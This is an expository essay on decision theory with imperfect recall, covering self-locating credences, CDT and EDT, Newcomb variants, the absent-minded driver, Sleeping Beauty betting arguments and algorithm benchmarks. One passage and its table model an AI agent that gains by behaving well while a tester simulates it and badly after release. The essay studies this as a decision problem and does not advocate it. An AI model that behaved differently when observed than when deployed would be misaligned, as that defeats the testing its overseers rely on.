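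The difficulty comes from the jump at zero. If the predictor instead ran one copy of the agent and poisoned the wine only if the copy drank, the best plan would be to drink with probability 1/202. If it ran a hundred copies and poisoned the wine if any of them drank, the best probability would be about 1/20,000. These plans are ratifiable, and they get closer to never drinking as the number of copies grows.

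Allowing fanciful beliefs would not solve the general problem. Cooper and colleagues consider a dependant whose F is a staircase of equal steps along the line F(p) = p. All the policies on one step have the same effect, and they are best for a whole range of payoffs. But the agent's self-locating beliefs must not depend on the payoffs, so a policy on the step is ratifiable throughout that range only if the agent believes that its choice makes no difference to what the dependant does. It would then find every randomised policy acceptable. A theory that always accepted the best plan would therefore give almost no guidance here, even if the steps were so small that the dependant was nearly an exact copy.

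All these results also assume that the dependants make independent draws. To show why this matters, Cooper and colleagues return to the $1 boxes, but with a predictor that runs one copy and puts $3 in a box the copy doesn't take. If the copy and the real agent toss separate coins, choosing a box at random earns 50 cents on average. If they share a coin, the agent always buys an empty box, so the best plan is to buy nothing. But whatever a follower of CDT expects the copy to do, at least one box has an even chance or better of holding the $3, so it is worth at least $1.50 on average and costs only $1. So any credence in being the real agent makes buying a box look better than buying nothing.

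### Are these credences really beliefs?

A critic could say that these credences are tailored to produce the desired choice. People usually form a view of their situation from the evidence and then decide what to do. Cooper and colleagues start with the best plan and look for credences that would lead a follower of CDT to accept it. They do rule out one kind of tailoring by requiring that the credences not depend on the payoffs. If the police doubled the difference that each twin's cooperation makes to the sentences, Dorothea's credence would still be 6/7.

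But the method leaves the credences almost entirely free. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, equal weights of 1 give the familiar credence of 1/2 and advantage of 499,500. One could instead give the copy a weight of 3 and an influence of 1/3. The credence is then 3/4, and the advantage of one-boxing is

(3/4) × (1/3) × 1,000,000 − (1/4) × 1,000 = 249,750.

If the real agent has weight 9 and the copy has weight 1, the credence falls to 1/10 and the advantage to 99,900. Changing the weights can produce any credence strictly between 0 and 1, and taking one box is better at every such credence.

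If a predictor runs copies of the agent, the agent can be right or wrong about whether she is one of them, and the number of copies suggests a natural credence. Dorothea's 6/7 is different, because it doesn't require anyone to be simulating her. It seems better read as a measure of how strongly Theodora's behaviour responds to Dorothea's policy than as Dorothea's credence about where she is.

Cooper and colleagues' treatment of evidence supports this reading. They allow an agent to have some credence in being at decision points where it would see something different from what it sees now, partly because CDT could otherwise fail to support the best plan, as it does for the twins with different shoes. Dorothea could reply that a simulation of her would include her shoes, but she would then need some reason to think that Theodora, or anyone else, was running one.

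Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that no way of assigning purely self-locating credences is ever rationally compelling, and that in practice these credences encode the agent's goals. On this view, weighted credences are no more suspect than ordinary thirding, but they give Dorothea no independent reason to follow the best plan, because they only express her aim of following it.

There seems to be no direct reply to the construction in print, but recent work bears on it. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines views that favour some possible locations over others, and finds that they lead to puzzles about deferring to known chances. The weights can produce a puzzle of this kind. Suppose a fair coin determines whether an agent with a weight of 1 or a dependant with a weight of 3 makes a single choice. Ordinary thirding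 gives each a credence of 1/2. The weighted credence in being the dependant is 3/4, so the agent's credence would have to differ from the coin's known chance of 1/2.

Other writers question parts of the construction. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing and argues that CDT is unsuited to the Sleeping Beauty problem, so anyone it persuades would reject both thirding and CDT here. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects to betting arguments that assume Beauty should maximise the expected value of her bets. He finds that her best betting strategy is the same before the experiment and on waking, which fits the theorem's claim about the best plan. He also finds that, under a strategy that is optimal in the long run, halfers are vulnerable to bets that guarantee a loss but thirders are not. This result supports thirding, but not the extra weights.

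People also disagree about whether results in decision problems should affect self-locating beliefs at all. The forum post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses people who find a view such as thirding compelling until they see what it implies when combined with EDT, and it defends the combination. If bad results are no reason to give up a credence, then good results are no reason to adopt one. That would weaken the case for the weighted credences, which have little else in their favour when nobody is running copies.

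One could also do without the credences. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* looks for the correct decision without calculating the probability of being in any particular position. Dorothea could do the same by maximising U(p), as followers of policy-based theories do. A follower of CDT can't do this, because she has to judge a single act by what it causes, and that depends on which decision point she is at.

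## Why can an agent who reasons from inside the problem miss the best plan?

A follower of CDT with thirding beliefs will never see a reason to depart from the best plan, but she may also see no reason to depart from a much worse one. For example, Dorothea, the twin who can cooperate or defect, does best by cooperating with probability 0.88, but if she expects always to defect, she sees no reason to change. Which stable policy an agent ends up following depends partly on her decision theory and partly on how she searches for a policy.

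### Two pairings that accept the best plan

The guarantee for CDT with thirding is Proposition 3 in Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper. Cooper and colleagues' theorem about weighted credences generalises it, and the same proof works here. If an action B looks better than an action A that the agent sometimes takes, moving a tiny probability e from A to B throughout the information set raises the average payoff by about

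e × (expected visits to the set) × (advantage of B under CDT with thirding).

A plan that isn't ratifiable therefore can't be the best one. For example, a driver who continues with probability 1/2 makes 1.5 visits per trip on average, and continuing looks better to him than exiting by 2/3. By the formula, raising the probability to 0.51 should gain him 1.5 × 2/3 × 0.01 = 0.01. He gains 0.0097, and the difference of 0.0003 comes from trips on which the change affects his choices at both intersections.

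The second pairing is EDT with what Tewolde and colleagues call generalised double halving, which extends halfing to problems with several information sets. An agent at one of these sets rules out the courses of events that never reach it and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. The word "double" comes from a dispute among halfers about Sleeping Beauty. David Lewis thought that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/2 on waking and 2/3 once she learns that it is Monday, whereas a double halfer gives 1/2 both times.

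Every trip takes the absent-minded driver to an intersection, so a double halfer following the best plan still believes, while on the road, that he has a 1/3 chance of ending up in the disastrous area. Learning that he is at the first intersection doesn't change this probability, whereas under Lewis's rule it would rise to 1/2. As before, combining halfing with EDT leads him to the best plan.

A similar result holds at any information set. What an agent does there can't affect the probability that she reaches it at all, so maximising her expected payoff at that set is the same as maximising the average payoff of the whole problem, with her behaviour at other information sets held fixed.

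With only one information set, an agent using EDT with double halving accepts only the best plan. With two or more, it can settle on a worse one. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, the agent chooses Left, Centre or Right at one information set, which it may visit twice, and X or Y at another. The sequence Left, Right, X pays 5, the sequence Right, Y pays 1, and every other sequence pays nothing.

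| Policy | Average payoff | CDT with thirding | EDT with double halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, then X | 0 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Right, then Y | 1 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Left or Right with equal probability, then X | 1.25 | Accepts | Accepts |

A follower of CDT who expects to choose Centre gains nothing by choosing Left once, because she would still choose Centre on the next visit. A follower of EDT sees that randomising between Left and Right on both visits would earn 1.25. But if she expects to choose Right and then Y, she can't do better without changing her behaviour at both information sets, and she considers only one at a time.

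Tewolde and colleagues prove that EDT with double halving accepts every best plan, and that CDT with thirding accepts every policy that EDT with double halving accepts. In problems without absent-mindedness, the two pairings are equivalent, and both can accept a plan that isn't the best. Piccione and Rubinstein describe someone who chooses left or right, forgets the choice, and must then choose again. Going right twice is best, but someone who expects to go left on one occasion can't gain by going right on the other.

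### Betting against the other pairings

The bets offered to the absent-minded driver guaranteed a loss for a halfer who follows CDT and for a thirder who follows EDT. Briggs's *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010) gives similar bets for Sleeping Beauty and proves that the other two pairings are safe.

The first set of bets comes from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that costs her 13 after heads and pays 16 after tails. The bookmaker then sleeps and wakes when she does, so that he never knows more than she does. At each waking he offers a bet that pays 11 after heads and costs 9 after tails. If she always accepts, she loses 2 either way, because after tails she takes the second bet twice. Briggs's own set has a Sunday bet that pays 17 after heads and costs 14 after tails, and a waking bet that costs 19 after heads and pays 6 after tails. If she always accepts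 these, she also loses 2 either way.

Both Sunday bets look favourable to everyone. The table gives the value of each waking bet to Beauty when she wakes.

| | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with halfing | 1.00 | −6.50 |
| EDT with thirding | −8.33 | 1.67 |
| CDT with thirding | −2.33 | −2.33 |
| EDT with halfing | −3.50 | −3.50 |
| True average per experiment | −3.50 | −3.50 |

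EDT with halfing gives a bet's average gain per experiment. CDT with thirding gives that average divided by 1.5, the expected number of wakings, so the two pairings always accept the same bets. They accept only bets that gain on average per experiment, and no collection of such bets can lose on both heads and tails. Briggs extends this result to agents who learn something between bets. The proof assumes that Beauty is certain to make the same choice at wakings she can't tell apart, and that she learns nothing about the coin from accepting a bet.

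Halpern proposed a set of bets against thirders, but it works only if the bookmaker deceives Beauty. After tails, she would lose 15 on the Sunday bet and win 10 on each waking bet. If the bookmaker offers the waking bet both times, she comes out ahead. If he offers it only on Monday, a thirder who knows this can infer from the offer that it is Monday, and turns it down.

The guarantee for EDT with halfing is less secure. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2017) describes bets that guarantee a loss for followers of EDT, whether they are halfers or thirders. His argument requires Beauty's act to be evidence about what she does when her information is different but symmetric, as well as when it is the same. The earlier example with red and blue rooms met this requirement, because Beauty treated her choice in one room as evidence about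 her choice in the other.

The definition that Tewolde and colleagues use rules this out, because under it a choice is evidence only about other points in the same information set. With her choice in the blue room held fixed, a halfer in the red room values Left at 1.5 and Right at 1, so she presses Left, which is the best plan. But it is hard to see why a follower of EDT should accept this restriction, since the room's colour gives Beauty no reason to think she would reason differently in the other room. CDT with thirding doesn't need the restriction.

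### Accepting the best plan without finding it

In Conitzer's *Three Awakenings* example, a follower of CDT misses a good plan even though her credences are not in dispute. Beauty wakes three times, with no coin toss, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets 200 if she never presses Right, 300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and 100 if she presses it all three times. She is sure that her other two choices match each other. If both are Left, pressing Right now raises her payoff from 200 to 300. If both are Right, it raises her payoff from 0 to 100. She therefore presses Right every time and earns 100, although pressing Left every time would earn 200.

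Randomising creates a better policy but doesn't remove the bad one. If she presses Right with probability r, her average payoff is

200 + 300r − 1,200r² + 800r³.

This is highest at r ≈ 0.15, where it is about 221. That policy is ratifiable, but so is always pressing Right.

A small testing problem in Tewolde and colleagues' 2026 benchmark paper has the same structure. An AI agent gets 10 for behaving badly after its release and 1 for behaving well. Before releasing it, a tester simulates it with probability 4/5, and if it behaves well, simulates it a second time with probability 4/5. If it behaves badly in a simulation, it gets nothing. An agent that behaves well with probability p therefore earns, on average,

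(0.2 + 0.16p + 0.64p²)(10 − 9p).

The next table lists every ratifiable policy in four problems, with average payoffs in brackets. Each number outside the brackets is the probability of taking one box, cooperating, pressing Left or behaving well, depending on the problem.

| Problem | Lower stable policy | Dividing policy | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, majority of three copies | 0 (1,000) | 0.0002 (999.92) | 0.9998 (1,000,000.08) |
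| Dorothea and Theodora, first version | 0 (2.08) | 0.36 (1.68) | 0.88 (2.19) |
| Three Awakenings | 0 (100) | 0.15 (79) | 0.85 (221) |
| Agent tested before release | 0 (2.00) | 0.02 (1.998) | 0.55 (2.43) |

In each case, CDT with thirding allows the policy in the middle column because the slope of the average payoff is zero there, even though the payoff is at a low point. In the first three problems, this is the worst possible policy. It is also unstable, because an agent who expects to cooperate, or take one box, slightly more often than the policy prescribes will want to do so even more often, and one who expects to do so slightly less often will want to do so even less.

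The policies that CDT rejects are just as odd. With three copies and a majority rule, always taking one box earns only eight cents less than the best plan, but it isn't ratifiable. If all the copies take one box, no single copy can change the majority, so the only difference an agent sees in switching to both boxes is the extra 1,000 it would get if it were real. Always taking both boxes is ratifiable because no single copy could get the box filled by switching. Similarly, Dorothea earns 2.08 whether she always cooperates or always defects, but only defecting is ratifiable.

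The policy an agent ends up with therefore depends on how she revises it. If she starts out certain to take one box and switches outright to whatever looks better, she switches to taking both boxes and then has no reason to switch back. If she instead adjusts her policy in small steps, her probability of taking one box falls from 1 to 0.9998 and stays there. In the other three problems too, switching outright leads from the top of the range to the bottom, while small steps lead to the best plan from any starting point above the dividing policy.

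The original driver can't get stuck on a worse plan in this way, because the best plan is his only ratifiable policy. However, he would alternate forever between exiting and continuing if he switched completely to whichever action looked better each time he reconsidered.

### How should the agent choose among stable policies?

A follower of CDT could adopt an extra rule, as Neal does in the insurance problem, and choose the ratifiable policy with the highest value. If "value" means the average payoff from the start, this rule always selects the best plan, because the best plan is always ratifiable. But applying the rule requires comparing whole policies, and CDT's calculation at a decision point only compares acts. If Dorothea has good evidence that she always defects, she can use the extra rule to see that she has settled on the wrong policy, but according to CDT she should still defect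 now.

Conitzer gives a good reason not to change the agent's credences to get rid of the bad policies. In a variant of Three Awakenings, a biased coin lands heads 99% of the time. If it lands heads, Beauty faces the original payoffs, and if it lands tails, she gets 100 each time she presses Left. She wakes three times either way, so halfers and thirders agree that her credence in heads should be 0.99, and with that credence she always presses Right. If she instead gave heads a credence of 0.01, she would always press Left and earn more on average, even though her credence would be plainly wrong.

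Conitzer uses this to answer James Shaw, who used a game to argue for halfing. In the game, Beauty wakes once after heads and four times after tails. A thirder who follows CDT earns 200, but always pressing Left would earn 250 on average. CDT can go wrong even when the credences are beyond dispute, so Shaw's game is weak evidence that the thirder's credences are wrong.

EDT with double halving needs no extra rule in any of the four problems in the table. The agent has a single information set in each, so the theory compares all policies directly and accepts only the best. It does need an extra rule when the agent has to coordinate across different information sets, as in the example with Right and Y.

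Policy-based theories avoid both difficulties by choosing what to do at all information sets at once, so as to maximise the average payoff. No inferior policy is stable for an agent who follows one of these theories. But she has to treat her present deliberation as settling what happens at every decision point, including any she has already passed, and a follower of CDT will deny that it does. She also has to judge policies as of the start of the problem, even if she has since learned that following the best plan will leave her worse off, as in counterfactual mugging.

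Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", although they don't claim to have resolved the paradox. One resolution they mention is to give up maximising expected payoff at an information set if the agent's own actions affect how likely she is to be at each point in it. Leonard Savage's standard theory of expected utility assumes that the possible states of the world don't depend on the agent's act. But whether the driver is at the second intersection depends on what she did at the first, so "being at the second intersection" isn't a state in Savage's sense.

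### How hard is it to find each kind of policy?

Finding the best plan directly also takes more computation. If the agent remembers everything, she can find it in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size. With imperfect recall, she can't do this unless P = NP. The table gives the results for one agent, as summarised in *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). "High precision" means that the permitted error can be exponentially small, and "moderate precision" means that it can't.

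| What the agent looks for | High precision | Moderate precision |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan (whether one reaches a target payoff) | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Policy stable under EDT with double halving | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| Policy stable under CDT with thirding | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

PLS is a class of problems that can be solved by repeated local improvement, though this may take an enormous number of steps. CLS contains similar problems in which the improvements are smooth. Computer scientists think that neither class has a fast general method, but that both are easier than NP-complete problems. The results for EDT assume a fixed limit on the number of actions at each information set.

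The order of difficulty follows from which policies each theory accepts. Any best plan is stable under EDT with double halving, and any policy stable under EDT is stable under CDT, so a method that finds a best plan also finds a policy stable under either theory. The extra rule for followers of CDT does not make the search easier, because the best ratifiable policy is the best plan. Tewolde and colleagues prove that even deciding whether some ratifiable policy reaches a given payoff is NP-hard.

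Finding exact answers is even harder, partly because the probabilities may be irrational numbers. For example, the hitchhiker facing three copies should pay with probability (17 − √33)/16.

With several players, there may be no Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player would gain by changing theirs alone. *Imperfect-Recall Games* describes a footballer who picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again just before taking a penalty. The shot can succeed only if the two choices match. If the footballer always shoots to one side, the goalkeeper will dive that way. If the footballer randomises, the two choices often fail to match, and always choosing one side would be better. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extended Piccione and Rubinstein's test to several players and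 proved that some set of policies always passes it. So a hitchhiker and a rescuer with aims of her own always have policies that are stable in CDT's sense, even if they have no Nash equilibrium.

### Searching larger problems

The 61 problems in Tewolde and colleagues' benchmark have up to 23 million nodes and come in three types. In the first, a tester simulates an agent in one or more scenarios before releasing it. In the second, an agent searches a network for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, and for privacy reasons must forget everyone it finds unsuitable. The third type is randomly generated trees.

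The researchers compared eight methods. One is Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best plan if it finishes. The other seven look for ratifiable policies. Three of these are versions of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the policy a small step in the direction that raises the average payoff fastest. Four are versions of regret matching, a method used in poker programs. Regret matching keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current policy, and chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals.

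Most runs had a limit of four hours. The seven methods other than Gurobi each started from 12 random policies, and the researchers report the median result.

| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it matched the highest payoff found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 28% | 36% |
| Gradient descent | 72% | 44% |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 72% | 44% |
| AMSGrad (gradient descent with adaptive steps) | 98% | 61% |
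| Regret matching | 84% | 70% |
| Regret matching+ | 90% | 70% |
| Predictive regret matching | 79% | 74% |
| Predictive regret matching+ | 80% | 70% |

On a testing problem with 13,000 nodes, Gurobi took over four minutes to find the best plan, and regret matching reached the same payoff in about a second. On one with 540,000 nodes, Gurobi had reached a payoff of 6.41 when it ran out of time, while regret matching reached 8.54 in under 20 seconds. Regret matching also has no step size to tune, whereas the researchers tried 27 settings for AMSGrad on each problem and used the best.

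Inferior stable policies seem to have caused little trouble in the smaller problems. In the cases reported in detail where Gurobi finished, and so established the best payoff, the other methods reached it too. Some random trees were harder. On one with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi found a policy worth 0.69 before running out of time, while no other method exceeded 0.65. The researchers also constructed a problem in which both gradient descent and regret matching settle on a policy arbitrarily worse than the best plan.

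Starting from several random policies and keeping the best result is an easy precaution. If Dorothea did this with 12 starting points and adjusted each in small steps, the chance that all 12 would lead her to defect is about five in a million. But to pick the best one, she would have to compare the policies by their average payoffs from the start of the problem.

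## Does the argument hold if the predictor does not simulate the agent?

An agent who might be a copy run by the predictor has a causal reason to take one box. But a predictor could use statistics instead, as an insurer does, without copying anyone. Neal argues that the agent should then take both boxes, as CDT recommends. Followers of EDT and functional decision theory need not accept this, because those theories can recommend one box even to an agent who is sure it is not a copy.

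### Predicting from categories

Suppose the predictor sorts people by ordinary facts, such as birthplace, height and whether they have taken a philosophy course. People in different categories differ on average in almost everything, so they probably differ in how often they take one box. The predictor estimates the share of one-boxers in each category and bases its forecasts on these shares.

If the predictor always forecast the more common choice in a category, its accuracy would usually differ between one-boxers and two-boxers. Neal shows how it can make the two accuracies equal by randomising. In one example, 80% of people are in category A, where 5% take one box, and 20% are in category B, where 55% do. Forecasting the more common choice correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If the predictor instead forecasts one-boxing for everyone in B and for a random 13.9% of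 people in A, it correctly predicts 77% of each group. With the usual amounts, this gives the following average winnings.

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| People in category A | 139,000 | 140,000 |
| People in category B | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Everyone | 770,000 | 231,000 |

Overall, one-boxers earn more than three times as much as two-boxers, but within each category two-boxers earn 1,000 more. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because 73% of one-boxers are in B, where the box is always full.

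An agent who knows that it is in A, and how the predictor treats A, has a 13.9% chance of finding the million whether it takes one box or both. EDT then agrees with CDT that the agent should take both boxes. The theories disagree only if the agent doesn't know its category, or doesn't know how people in that category tend to choose, because taking one box is then evidence that the box contains the million. An agent could easily not know its category if the predictor used gene variants or brain volume.

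Neal discusses a story about a game-show contestant who is a philosophy graduate student. The predictor asked her only whether she was one, and her classmates have just scoffed at someone for taking one box. She doesn't notice that she could work out from this, before she chooses, that her own box is probably empty. She therefore isn't facing Newcomb's problem.

Knowing one's category doesn't always have this effect. Neal calculates what an agent should believe if it knows its category but has little idea how people in it choose. If a predictor is 70% accurate overall and uses two categories of equal size, the agent should still think the forecast is 70% likely to be right. If the agent's category contains only a fifth of people, this falls to about 63%. In the most lopsided case, where the agent also has definite expectations about how each category chooses, the forecast is 77% likely to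 be right if the agent takes one box and 29% likely if it takes both. Neal says this case doesn't meet the conditions for Newcomb's problem. But EDT still recommends taking one box, because the two figures average 53% and the average only has to exceed 50.05%.

To collect its data, the predictor has to watch people who believe that the money is real and that its forecasts are accurate. Its forecasts aren't accurate yet, so it must deceive these people, perhaps by bribing others to pose as past participants. If the data don't support the accuracy it claimed, it claims a lower accuracy to a new sample, and repeats this until the claim is true. Some evidence suggests that this could work. Neal reports a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. The program did not exist,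 but 65% of the people took one box. A simple rule using the earlier answers would have been right about 70% of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers, although this figure is probably too high because the researchers chose the rule after seeing the results.

People in the first sample are deceived into thinking that they face a working predictor, so later participants may wonder, rather like the copy, whether they are in a sample too. If they are, taking one box makes the predictor slightly more likely to fill other people's boxes. But it does not affect what is in their own box, so participants who care only about their own winnings should still take both.

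### One forecast for everyone

Neal also describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone in a population, such as the adults of Toronto. The predictor fills every opaque box if most of them would take one box, and otherwise leaves all the opaque boxes empty. Participants know that 80% of the population would make the same choice, but not which choice.

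Suppose a participant starts out thinking that the majority is equally likely to favour either choice, and regards himself as typical. If he takes one box, his probability that most people do so becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

EDT therefore values taking one box at 800,000 and taking both at 201,000. But every box in Toronto has the same contents, so the city's two-boxers always leave with 1,000 more than its one-boxers. Neal concludes that one-boxers can't defend their choice here by pointing out that they end up richer.

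They could, though, if they compared cities. If 80% of people take one box in half the cities and 20% do in the other half, one-boxers across all the cities win 800,000 on average and two-boxers 201,000. Neal accepts a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperators may do better on average because they tend to come from more cooperative groups. He replies that people can't choose their group. So the two sides agree about the winnings but disagree about whether to compare a participant with everyone who makes the same choice or only with people in the same city.

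Neal's voting example makes the EDT comparison less attractive. A tolerant, conscientious voter supports the liberal candidate, but most conscientious people support the conservative. She thinks her decision whether to vote is a sign of whether other conscientious people will vote. Under EDT, she should therefore stay at home, even if voting is no burden, because her voting would be evidence of a high conservative turnout.

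### From the smoking lesion to the boxes

Neal's argument for two-boxing starts from the smoking lesion problem. Nearly everyone accepts CDT's advice to smoke in this problem, because the lesion causes the cancer and smoking is harmless. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of people with the lesion get cancer and 1% of people without it do. Smoking is worth 1,000 and avoiding cancer is worth 1,000,000.

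Suppose also that 80% of smokers have the lesion, but only 20% of non-smokers do. A smoker then has a 20.6% chance of avoiding cancer, and a non-smoker has a 79.4% chance. Someone who applies EDT to these figures values smoking at 207,000 and abstaining at 794,000, and so abstains. But smoking doesn't cause the lesion, and it is worth an extra 1,000 whether or not the person has the lesion.

Defenders of EDT usually respond with the "tickle defence", which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, they can notice this desire, or tickle, before they decide. They can infer from the desire that they probably have the lesion. Once they have taken the desire into account, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion, so EDT recommends smoking.

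Yudkowsky and Soares note that the defence also yields a version of EDT that recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An agent who could sense whatever the predictor had detected would learn nothing more about the forecast by choosing. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, avoids this by arguing that two prisoners may share a way of deliberating as well as a set of desires, and that neither can tell where the deliberation will lead until it ends. A prisoner's choice therefore remains evidence about the other's, however well she knows her own inclinations. The same could be true of an agent and a predictor.

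Neal then changes the lesion so that it also works through deliberation. Everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless. The lesion makes people more likely to follow a decision rule that tells them to smoke. They have no tickle to notice, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining, but Neal thinks they should still smoke.

Ahmed and Eells considered cases like this and rejected them. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also cause smoking among people who had never heard of the link with cancer, so it couldn't work only through their decision rules. Eells argued that a lesion couldn't affect which rule a rational person follows. Neal replies that we can suppose everyone knows about the link. He also points out that many people have thought carefully about Newcomb's problem for decades and still disagree, so some must be following a mistaken rule. Both replies seem right, and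 although the story is far-fetched, the original lesion is too.

It is less clear that people's intuitions about the original lesion case should carry over. A follower of EDT can say that smoking was right in that case because of the tickle, so removing the tickle may change the answer. Neal responds by imagining a cheap test for the lesion. He thinks EDT would recommend paying for the test and then smoking regardless of the result, which seems irrational.

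Whether EDT gives this advice depends on what the person already believes. With the figures above, someone who is confident that they will abstain already has about a 79% chance of avoiding cancer. The test is worth up to 1,000 to them, because it would let them smoke without treating this as bad news. But someone who thinks they are equally likely to have the lesion or not values taking the test and then smoking at only 501,000, compared with 794,000 for abstaining, so they would refuse even a free test. Neither attitude to information is attractive. Ahmed replies to a similar argument that people face different problems before and after a test, because their choice is evidence about the result only beforehand.

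Neal's last step is from the lesion to the category predictor. He imagines a town whose Norwegian and Italian families differ in religion, diet and reading. The predictor might use church lists, library records or bowling scores, and a participant does not know which of these matter or why. Taking both boxes earns 1,000 more whatever the causes are, so Neal concludes that the participant should take both even without knowing them. He suggests that people who take one box engage in what Shafir and Tversky call "quasi-magical thinking", which is easier to fall into when the causes are obscure.

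This is the dominance argument again, and it won't persuade a follower of EDT, who thinks the choice is evidence about what the predictor found. But Neal's series of cases shows where the disagreement starts. Anyone who would abstain when the lesion affects decision rules can consistently take one box from a category predictor.

*Newcomb University*, a short play by Elga (2020), also gives a reason to be wary of using intuitions in this way. It presents two cases with the same structure that make opposite theories look foolish. In one, a follower of CDT keeps putting his finger in special electrical outlets. If an outlet predicts that he will touch it, it shocks him when he does and would shock him more severely if he didn't. If it predicts that he won't, touching it would only play a pleasant tune. Touching is better whatever the outlet has predicted, but the outlets predict so well that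 he always gets a shock and has never heard the tune.

In the other case, a follower of EDT wants to spare her visitor pain. A device gave the visitor 20 shocks last week if it predicted that she would not shock the visitor today. She therefore decides to shock the visitor, and covers her ears so that she can't hear whether the visitor was shocked last week. Elga suspects that incidental details mislead people about at least one of the cases, and concludes that each side needs to explain why the opposing intuition is tempting. Neal tries to do this for one-boxing by appealing to quasi-magical thinking, but followers of EDT can use the tickle defence to explain why smoking seems right.

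### Is it enough to compute the same function?

Functional decision theory distinguishes predictors from lesions without relying on the possibility that the agent is in a simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly, both will show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. They call this relation "subjunctive dependence". If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colours are only correlated, since repainting one wouldn't change the other.

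The predictor's model could be a computer simulation, a mental picture or notes on scrap paper. It doesn't need to have experiences, so an agent who is certain of being real can still take one box. Errors in the model weaken the prediction's dependence on the agent's choice but don't remove it. But Neal treats a simulation without consciousness like a category predictor, and would take both boxes.

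Functional decision theory's recommendation is less clear with a category predictor, which has no model of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a test that separates Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. Before the prediction, a follower of CDT would gladly bind herself to take one box, since this would cause the predictor to fill it, but she wouldn't bind herself to give up smoking, since this wouldn't protect her from cancer. By this test, a predictor that uses height and birthplace is like the lesion, because a binding promise to take one box wouldn't change her height or birthplace and so wouldn't affect the forecast.

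Neal argues that functional decision theory has a problem whether it recommends one box or both. If it recommends both here, its followers end up poorer on average than one-boxers, which is the objection they raise against CDT. If it recommends one, the reason must be that earlier participants, whose choices the predictor recorded, used the same decision function, which Neal finds extravagant.

A small number of such people might be enough. Suppose the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the share of one-boxers it found in the agent's category. If more than one in a thousand people in that category used the agent's decision function, a change in its output would change this probability by more than 1/1,000, which is enough to justify leaving the extra thousand. If the predictor goes by the majority, as in the impersonal problem, these people matter only if there are enough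 of them to change the majority. So the recommendation can depend on exactly who counts as using the same function.

The philosopher William MacAskill objected in 2019 that there may be no fact about whether two systems compute the same function. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and the reverse. It could be computing a different function or the same one in a different notation, depending on what its users take the sign to mean. MacAskill also objected that there is no sharp line between prediction and mere correlation. If a lesion determined both what people chose and what was in the box, functional decision theory would recommend taking both boxes. If someone looked at the lesion and filled the box accordingly, the theory would presumably recommend taking one, although the extra person seems to make no important difference.

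Yudkowsky and Soares had already said that they take no position on what kind of thing a computation is, and that they speak of shared functions to simplify the explanation. They also argue that people can often tell when someone is predicting them and reason sensibly about it without a general theory. This is a reasonable answer when the predictor's model is accurate, because any sensible way of matching the agent's options to the model's outputs will do. It helps much less when the predictor is crude, because the recommendation then depends on how the options are matched to the outputs.

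The table compares the theories' recommendations, assuming that a copy would care about the real agent's winnings.

| | Simulation that seems real from the inside | Accurate model without experiences | Statistics about categories | Lesion that affects the decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes | Smoke |
| EDT without a tickle | One box | One box | One box, if the choice is still evidence | Abstain |
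| Functional decision theory | One box | One box | Depends on whether enough people in the data use the same function | Smoke |

Cooper and colleagues suggest a way for a follower of CDT to take one box in the second column too. Perhaps an agent should treat anything that acts exactly as it does as a copy of itself, even if nobody is running a simulation. The agent would then have some credence that it is the prediction. It would control either the act or the forecast, without knowing which, whereas in functional decision theory its decision settles both.

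A category doesn't act exactly as the agent does, so this suggestion doesn't obviously cover Neal's predictor. One could relax it to include anything whose behaviour the agent expects to vary with its own policy, which is how Cooper and colleagues define a dependant. But an agent might also expect the presence of a lesion to vary with its policy. It would then give some credence to being the lesion, and under CDT it would choose not to smoke. To avoid this, the agent must decide which correlations count before it forms its self-locating beliefs.

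### Can a two-boxer accept the driver's plan?

The absent-minded driver's problem has no predictor. One person makes both choices, and the plan he makes in the bar causes what he does at each intersection. If he follows CDT with thirding beliefs, he can also accept that plan on the road. Someone who accepts the plan for these reasons can therefore take both boxes from a category predictor without contradiction. But under CDT with thirding, the same person should take one box if they might be an exact copy and would care about the real agent's winnings.

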